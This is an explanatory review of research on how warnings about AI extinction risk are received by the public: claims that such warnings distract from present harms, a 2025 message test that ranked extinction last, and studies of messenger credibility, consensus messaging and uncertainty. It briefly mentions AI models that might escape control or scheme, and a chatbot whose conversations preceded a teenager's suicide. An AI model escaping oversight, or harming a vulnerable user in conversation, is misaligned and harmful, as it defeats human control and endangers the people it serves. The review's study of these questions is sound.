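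Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the investment and the alarm. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concluded that the distraction argument was "largely unsupported", but allowed that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

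The legislative examples are good evidence against the strong claim that politicians had stopped dealing with present harms. They are weaker evidence against the claim that politicians would have done more without the extinction debate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for FLI, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

Swoboda and colleagues drew partly on work by Grunewald, who in 2023 examined policy, Google searches and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. Searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew after extinction became a major topic that spring, and funders kept giving. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Its new grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased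 AI, was $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five.

These numbers are evidence against a sudden collapse in support, but they can't rule out a slow decline. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may have been in preparation before the extinction statement. ChatGPT was also increasing interest in every AI topic at the time, which could have masked some distraction.

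*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, the number of papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms, rose from 318 to 1,213, and in 2025 safety papers outnumbered them for the first time.

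Silva sees this as part of a shift away from present harms to the public, especially to Black people. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. The definitions produced some of this contrast by counting most work on social bias as ethics, but Silva also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Papers almost never described racial harm as a safety problem, even when they showed that safety measures such as toxicity filters had harmed Black speakers.

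Still, in the same figures, ethics research's share of all papers rose from 4.6% in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, it fell to 4.2%, which fits the distraction hypothesis better. But safety and ethics together made up only about an eighth of the papers in 2025, so safety could have grown by attracting people who would otherwise have worked on neither.

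Safety researchers wrote mostly about topics other than catastrophe. About 72% of their papers were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended. Silva counted just 28 papers, or 1.3%, on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. The share motivated by concern about extinction is probably higher, because many people study interpretability for that reason. But counting all 1,282 safety papers from 2025 as effort diverted to doomsday scenarios would be just as misleading as relying on the 1.3% figure.

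The best evidence for Hanna and Bender's version is in the companies' own rules. Silva points out that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mostly require action when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or might escape control. Most contain no such trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory outcomes. If these frameworks determine what companies test, companies are less likely to test for discrimination. We don't know whether the companies would have written rules on discrimination or no rules at all if nobody had warned them about extinction.

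How much it matters if warnings distract from present harms depends on the size of the extinction risk. Hanna and Bender consider extinction imaginary, so for them any time a regulator spends on it is wasted, even if it takes no time from other problems. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept that extinction had drawn some attention away from other problems and think that was justified.

In May 2023, Arvind Narayanan co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asking whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had believed for over a year that he was wrong about extinction warnings distracting from present harms. He did not think the distraction had happened in policy either, because groups campaigning on safety and on ethics had often benefited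 from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

Bender still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her telling the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers. Her claim is about the companies' intent, so it could be true even if the public keeps paying attention to both the warnings and the harms.

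## A message test that ranked extinction last

People can worry about extinction from AI without acting on it. In October 2025, three organisations that want stricter AI rules tested which warnings would get Americans to act. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The organisations were the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

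### Picking the best and worst of four

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

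This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them. MaxDiff requires them to choose between messages, and picking the best and worst of four is much easier than ranking all 18.

Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so a given message came up about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in all. A simple score subtracts the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides the result by the number of times they saw it. If everyone chose at random, each message would be chosen as best about 885 times and as worst about as often, for a score of about zero. The counts below are invented.

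| Invented message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,239 | 531 | +0.20 |
| Extinction | 1,062 | 1,416 | −0.10 |
| Inequality | 177 | 531 | −0.10 |

The jobs message scores (1,239 − 531) ÷ 3,540 = 0.20. The extinction and inequality messages tie, although people reacted to them very differently. The extinction message was the best of the four 30% of the time and the worst 40%, while few people had strong feelings about the inequality message. The score doesn't show this difference, but a campaigner who needs a few committed volunteers might do better with the extinction message.

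### Who preferred what

Jobs had the highest average score of the six real themes. Messages about children also did well, and the three of them had the most consistent scores. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last.

The ranking varied with age. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters.

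Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore overstate their result in saying in their abstract that it did worst "across all demographics". *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, repeats the claim. The exception is a little surprising, since 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to object to the CAIS sentence in 2023, though that was a different question, asked over two years earlier.

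### Three explanations, mostly borrowed

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject. Reminders of death make people anxious, so they avoid or dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so they may not see how quickly self-improving AI could become dangerous. Finally, people engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

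The evidence for all three comes from research on other subjects, and the authors admit that applying it to AI is "inferential". Extinction ranked low in their test, but to show that fear of death was the reason, they would have had to vary how strongly a message reminded people of dying while keeping everything else the same.

The explanation about death also fits their own results badly. A weapon of mass destruction could kill the reader just as a rogue superintelligence could, yet the weapons theme did better. Their main example of an AI story that did move the public is also about death. Google searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. People may find it easier to think about someone else's death than their own, which could explain the response to the suicide but not the result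 for weapons.

The paper also describes extinction as a long-term threat. If that distance in time weakened the message, a nearer date should help. In an experiment at UC Merced in March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen groups that AI able to replace many kinds of worker would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Losing a job is very different from extinction, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that describing a threat as near may not make the message much more persuasive.

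The test best supports the idea that people need a personal connection, since most people have a job or a child in their lives. But mental health did poorly, mostly because of one message written as a personal story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero. A first-person story should have been easy to relate to, so a message's wording can evidently matter more than its subject.

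*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people have a real incident to picture.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. In July, participants heard about present problems and then about catastrophic risks, which many found implausible. In August, Engagious added the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect", but gave no figures. The story may not explain the whole effect, because Engagious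 also changed other parts of the script. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

### What last place means

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. One theme would have come last even if every message would have persuaded half the country to sign a petition, or if none would have persuaded anybody. The paper's description of existential risk messages as "ineffective" therefore goes beyond its evidence. Measuring effectiveness would require a comparison group that saw no message.

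The gap looks smaller when people rate each concern separately. For *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans that same month to rate 16 concerns from 0 to 4. Jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, but both averaged above 2, which meant "somewhat concerned". Many neighbouring concerns had scores too close to rank reliably. Relationships with AI came fifteenth, below superintelligence, although "Children & Relationships" is one of the two subjects Trippenbach and colleagues recommend to campaigners.

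The test also didn't measure what people believe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Although the two worries were about equally common, jobs ranked first in the message test and existential risk ranked last.

They also cite *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that both experts and the public think catastrophe is unlikely. This is incomplete because, although both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones, they also expected existential risks to have a much greater impact. Voters thought existential risks were more likely than experts did.

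People may also choose a message as a good reason to act and still not act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore do worse in a real campaign than in the survey. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) later found that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries, so people may now connect jobs to politics more often.

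Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One bad sentence lowered the result for mental health, and one or two could have done the same for existential risk. A warning of extinction can mention a probability, a Nobel laureate, a laboratory accident or the reader's grandchildren, and the test doesn't show which of these would work.

The test was run by campaigners with a view to defend. Three months earlier, in the press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation had argued that people see AI as making their lives worse "in deeply personal ways". Someone who expects personal messages to win may write better ones without meaning to. But the campaigners take existential risk seriously and want policies that reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction would come last. Given their motives, unintended bias toward the result they expected is a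 bigger worry than dishonesty, and an independent team could settle the question by writing new messages and repeating the test.

### The case for blunt warnings

Nate Soares, whose Harvard audience Kestin and Soares surveyed, wants people to say what they believe "loudly and often". In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and will treat fear of extinction as shameful if the speaker does. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the boldest worry the other guests would voice was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

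Soares also thinks a small request makes a grave warning hard to believe. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks people could reasonably be suspicious when someone who expects everyone to die asks for an annual report. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a milder version might have passed. Soares concedes the episode fits both views.

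Soares's main evidence is the praise he received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. They had much less success with celebrities they cold-emailed, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Soares discloses all this, but people who agree to read a book about extinction are an unusual group. They also had a whole book to persuade them, while Seismic's respondents had a sentence or so. Blunt warnings could work on officials with time to read and still do badly in a petition drive.

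Others at campaign groups think the problem is that people haven't heard the argument at all. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour, who originated ControlAI's campaign to lobby politicians directly, argues that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that think tanks wrongly act as if persuasion were the obstacle. In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were judging their own change, and some may have given the answer they thought Wilson wanted. Wilson's explanation also differed from what Seismic tested, which was much closer to slogans.

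Much of this dispute is about the campaign's purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over jobs and children will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. Engagious found some support for the approach, since participants in its first round backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

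But MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes anything less would be insufficient. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots has little reason to support a worldwide shutdown, and may stop campaigning once the chatbots have parental controls. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could stall at measures like that. Anyone who wants a shutdown will eventually have to explain the risk of extinction, even if they start with another issue.

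In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He was referring to a British group's study, which also found that extinction messages had largely failed. His complaint is close to Soares's worry about seeming suspicious, even though the two men want opposite things. It is unfair to campaigners who care about both jobs and extinction, but those who talk about jobs only because jobs test well risk looking dishonest, since the test results are public.

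### Attention is not yet mobilisation

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilisation. They described the CAIS statement as a success with the press and the public, but complained that little followed from it. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, posted ten months after they wrote this, shows that an extinction warning can reach an enormous audience, which they had never denied. To refute them, someone would need to show that people joined groups, gave money or changed their votes because of the thread.

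The petition against superintelligence, which FLI launched the day after Seismic's fieldwork ended, is better evidence because signing a petition is one of the actions the survey covered. But people may have signed it for reasons other than fear of extinction, and signing online takes very little effort.

No warning about extinction has had an effect comparable to that of local opposition to data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count showing that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had welcomed the industry, but both moved that summer to pause or restrict construction. This supports the argument for emphasising concrete harms, although data centres were not among the six themes that Seismic tested.

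If Lichtenberg is right that this anger prepared people to listen to Coxon, concrete complaints can help a blunt warning spread, and campaigners may not have to choose between them. Nobody has tested this properly. A researcher could randomly assign people to read about present harms, extinction, both or neither, then give them a real chance to write to their representative and count how many do.

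## Whether the messenger and the strength of the wording change credibility

How believable readers find an extinction warning may depend on how strongly it is worded and on whether it comes from, for example, a professor, a chief executive or an employee who has just resigned. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI, so most of the useful evidence comes from research on climate change, COVID-19 and official statistics.

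### The speaker's interests

Source credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. AI executives are usually stronger on expertise, though they may know how to train a model without knowing how governments and armies would cope with it. Their trustworthiness is harder to judge, because a warning about their own product can look either honest or self-serving.

Courts are wary of secondhand testimony, but many make an exception for a statement that went against the speaker's interests, because people seldom invent damaging things about themselves. An executive who warns that the company's product could kill everyone seems to be making such a statement. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that the executives who signed the CAIS sentence voluntarily listed their own product alongside nuclear war, and now seem baffled when the public believes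 them.

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster and colleagues tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Students read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing for weaker powers, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones.

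It's harder to tell what an AI executive gains or loses from a warning than what a criminal wants from the courts. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can both raise alarm and advertise the product, whether or not the speaker intends it. This is much the same case critics made in 2023, that a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and so one that can handle routine office work.

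Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to advertise AI, they show it organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, not endangering humanity. Investors may respond to different things from customers, but nobody seems to have tested whether an extinction warning makes either group more willing to spend money.

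People drew opposite conclusions even from the same post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10%, many took it as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years before there was a listing to promote, so the listing can't be the main reason for his views.

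A warning is good evidence that the speaker is worried only if an unworried person in the same position would be much less likely to give it. Suppose 60% of worried executives would warn the public, and so would 30% of unworried ones because it is good for business. A listener who initially thought an executive was as likely to be worried as not should, after hearing the warning, think it about 67% likely that the executive is worried. If 60% of worried professors would also give the warning, but only 5% of unworried ones would, the figure for a professor rises to 92%.

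Those figures are about sincerity, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Giving up money doesn't make anyone better at forecasting. Jacob Coxon's loss of his potential Anthropic equity makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that AI will kill everyone.

A speaker's request can also show whether the warning goes against their interests. An executive who asks for a limit that would hurt their own company more than its competitors is arguing against their own interests, like a criminal who argues for stronger courts. A request for licences that only rich companies can afford looks more self-serving. A warning with no request could be either.

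In Politico's poll, 26% of respondents thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore called this group "a loud minority". The question was about motive, so the result doesn't show how many people found the warnings convincing.

### Experiments on AI messages

Rethink Priorities said in 2023 that it would be fairly easy to test whether people react differently to different messengers. A reader had suggested that the public might be put off because most people warning about AI were "nerdy white men". Rethink Priorities doubted this, because women in its surveys were more worried about AI than men were, and more supportive of a pause.

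No one appears to have published an experiment yet that compares how credible people find the same extinction warning when it comes from an academic, an executive, a departing employee or a celebrity. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether credibility changes with the number of signatories, or when "extinction" is replaced with "catastrophe" or a stated probability.

The closest design comes from Meijuan Zhang (2026), who ran an experiment on 635 Chinese adults in April 2026 and released the raw data with a description of the method, but not the findings. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at an invented social media post about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly attributed it to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI, and asked how credible the information was. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", and Zhang's description doesn't mention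 extinction. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was around 0.4 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.)

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a larger experiment on 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental harms, or nothing (the control group), and attributed the text to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each text changed the average rating relative to the control group.

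| What the text was about | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefits of AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Environmental costs of AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect on people, and the messenger had almost none. Of the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger clearly affected only whether people preferred a refrigerator with AI. They cite a similar result from an earlier study of home heating by Hafner and colleagues, in which the four messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness but only the content of the message mattered.

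This is some evidence that the messenger matters less than people who argue about AI warnings assume. But Brodeur and colleagues' news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups heard from scientists, directly or indirectly, and neither messenger was selling AI. The experiment also measured beliefs, policy views and buying intentions, so it can't show whether people found one messenger more credible.

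The experiment is also relevant to the advertising theory. People who read about AI's harm to the environment became about nine points less inclined to use AI in future and about ten points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. So bad news about AI can put customers off. An extinction warning might work differently, since it implies that the product is powerful and news of environmental harm doesn't.

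Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, also randomised both the content and the source of messages. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. They measured support for regulation, which is an imperfect measure of credibility because people can support a rule without finding the messenger credible, or find the messenger credible without supporting the rule.

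Other studies used real warnings, which differ in both speaker and content. *Paper Summary*, a post on tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, describes questioning Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a news article or video. The items included Elon Musk's "last warning" and a CNN piece on Stephen Hawking. If Musk's video had moved viewers more than the Hawking item, the reason could have been Musk, his arguments or the editing.

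The same goes for the texts that Field gave to AI experts. Field chose Stuart Russell's text because he is a highly respected authority, and the text by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, because it tells a vivid story set in the near future. Even a clear difference between their effects wouldn't have shown whether authority or vividness caused it.

Engagious came closest to testing executives as messengers of catastrophic risk. But when it added the Hugging Face story to its script, it removed the warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, so either change could explain the better result. It also didn't randomly assign people to a script.

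*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. It includes a "Doomsday" set of articles about severe risks, but only to check that a single reading session can change views enough to measure. It doesn't compare a strongly worded warning with a milder version of the same warning.

A proper experiment would not be very expensive. It would need about 1,570 people per messenger to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two, or about 7,850 people for five messengers. Hoes and Gilardi used more people than that in their headline experiments.

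### When a scientist asks for a policy

If scientists lose credibility by demanding a policy, organisers have another reason to leave demands out, besides the signatures they might lose.

John Kotcher and colleagues tested how advocacy affects a climate scientist's credibility in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only gave information, one called for action in general, and two supported particular policies. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six posts, including the one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between the posts.

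So calling for a policy may not by itself do much harm to a scientist's credibility, but the particular policy matters. People might have thought nuclear power was a strange thing for a climate scientist to recommend, or simply disliked it. People could react to a ban on superintelligence as they did to nuclear power or as they did to emission limits. A ban follows directly from a fear of superintelligence, as emission limits follow from a fear of warming, but it would also stop something that some people want.

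The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Kotcher's fictional scientist could point to decades of measurements, whereas a researcher who warns of extinction is forecasting something that has never happened. The fictional scientist also owned no shares in a power company, while many signers of the July 2026 letter own shares in AI companies.

Americans also thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general in surveys of thousands of people between 2023 and 2025, described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was concern that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. That concern could make AI scientists' warnings more credible. Someone who thinks they are careless will be suspicious when they offer reassurance, but may readily believe them when they admit they fear their own work.

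Taking a side in party politics seems to damage credibility much more than asking for a policy does. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed over 4,000 Americans and told a random subset that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. *Nature* defended its decision and said it would endorse candidates again when the occasion demanded.

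The closest parallel would be FLI or CAIS endorsing a presidential candidate. A call for a prohibition that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have signed is much less partisan. Views of AI scientists also seem to be less politicised than views of climate scientists. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and two colleagues found this in the surveys that ScienceBlog describes, according to *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025). But those surveys ended in 2025, and the gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction from AI has since become clear. If one party adopts the issue, researchers who endorse that party's bill could lose credibility with the other party's voters, even if they never mention a candidate.

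### Telling people that experts agree

Like CAIS and FLI, climate campaigners have tried to show the public how many experts share their concern. They often cite the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of how many scientists agree rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers argued that this makes people somewhat more convinced that climate change is real and more worried about it, which in turn makes them more supportive of action.

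Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studied how people interpret science, reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He agreed that the message had changed people's estimates of how many scientists agreed. But he found that people who had seen it did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change, their worry or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message worked indirectly, by changing those estimates, and that Kahan had looked for the wrong effect. In 2019 they reported similar results from a sample of over 6,000.

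A later test in 27 countries, by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues including van der Linden (2024), suggests that both sides were partly right. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. It raised belief in climate change and worry about it by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists considered climate change a crisis, which made no further difference.

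AI has no equivalent of climate science's 97% figure, which is the share of a defined group that accepts a specific finding. Signature counts can't provide one. An honest summary of the AI Impacts survey is that many researchers think there is a small but serious chance of catastrophe, and plenty of others think there is hardly any.

Even if 97% of AI researchers did agree that extinction was possible, they would be agreeing about a forecast they couldn't check every year, as climate scientists can check theirs against temperatures. Critics could also point out that some of the experts work for AI companies, and organisations such as BCS could publish a list of experts who disagree. The climate results suggest that a strong consensus message mainly changes what people think experts believe, so a weaker one about AI probably wouldn't do much more.

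### Saying how uncertain you are

In the warnings of September 2026, Coxon used the word "could", Hubinger gave a figure of over 10%, and Jason Wolfe admitted he didn't know. A speaker might worry that admitting so much doubt makes a warning easier to ignore.

In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures on topics such as unemployment and the number of tigers in India. Some people saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal caution that the true number could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the caution was verbal.

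This would favour Hubinger's number over Coxon's "could". But the range around an unemployment figure comes from a known sampling method, so statisticians can calculate how wrong the figure is likely to be. Nobody can do that for the chance of extinction. If a researcher gives a range of 5% to 30%, people might trust the estimate more than they should because it looks precise.

The kind of uncertainty also affects credibility. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that people usually didn't mind error ranges and probabilities, and sometimes responded well to them, but that disagreement among experts tended to reduce trust or belief. That is discouraging for anyone warning about AI, because much of the uncertainty about extinction comes from expert disagreement. Speakers who choose to give a percentage still can't prevent public disagreement between experts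 such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

### Repeated warnings

Serazio opens his essay by describing alarm over a powerful model and out-of-control companies, along with calls for an immediate moratorium, then reveals that this was March 2023. Readers who have lived through several rounds of such alarm might stop listening.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether repeated warnings have made the people who give them less credible. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although warnings had become more frequent. The two figures may not be comparable. Even if they are, people may have worried less because they had got used to chatbots, while trusting the people who warned them as much as before. The fall also doesn't fit YouGov's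 trend, in which concern about extinction probably rose.

The same post describes a trial by the Social Change Lab, which found that extinction did less than any other AI harm it tested to make British adults willing to act. The trial compared different harms and did not test whether repeating a warning changes its effect.

Coxon's thread shows that warnings can still attract readers, but people can read a post without trusting its author. Politico's 26% can't show whether trust has changed either, without an earlier answer to the same question for comparison.

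Research on false alarms gives some reason for concern. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of past warnings had been false, presumably because people there had become less likely to take shelter. Later studies of how people respond to tornado warnings have had mixed results.

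A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and everyone can see whether the tornado came. The CAIS sentence has no date, so it can't become a false alarm by expiring, but its signatories also can't gain trust by being proved right by a deadline. Some of the 2026 warnings do give dates. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade, and in September Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance of irreversible loss of control within three years.

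If those three years pass safely, many people will probably think Christiano was wrong, even though he put the chance of a safe outcome at 85%. A listener who initially thought his estimate was as likely to be right as the view that there is practically no risk should still think it 46% likely that he was right. If his estimated 15% risk applied to every three-year period, that figure would fall to 34% after twelve safe years.

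The influence of a message's source may fade with time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. One article, on whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) explains this "sleeper effect" by saying that people forget where a message came from, so one from an untrustworthy source becomes more credible over time. Later researchers found the effect only under certain conditions.

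If the sleeper effect applies to warnings about AI, an executive's warning might gain credibility as people forget who gave it, and a warning from Hinton might lose some of the advantage of his name. But people who follow the news are reminded of the speakers every few weeks, so they would find the source much harder to forget than Hovland and Weiss's students did.
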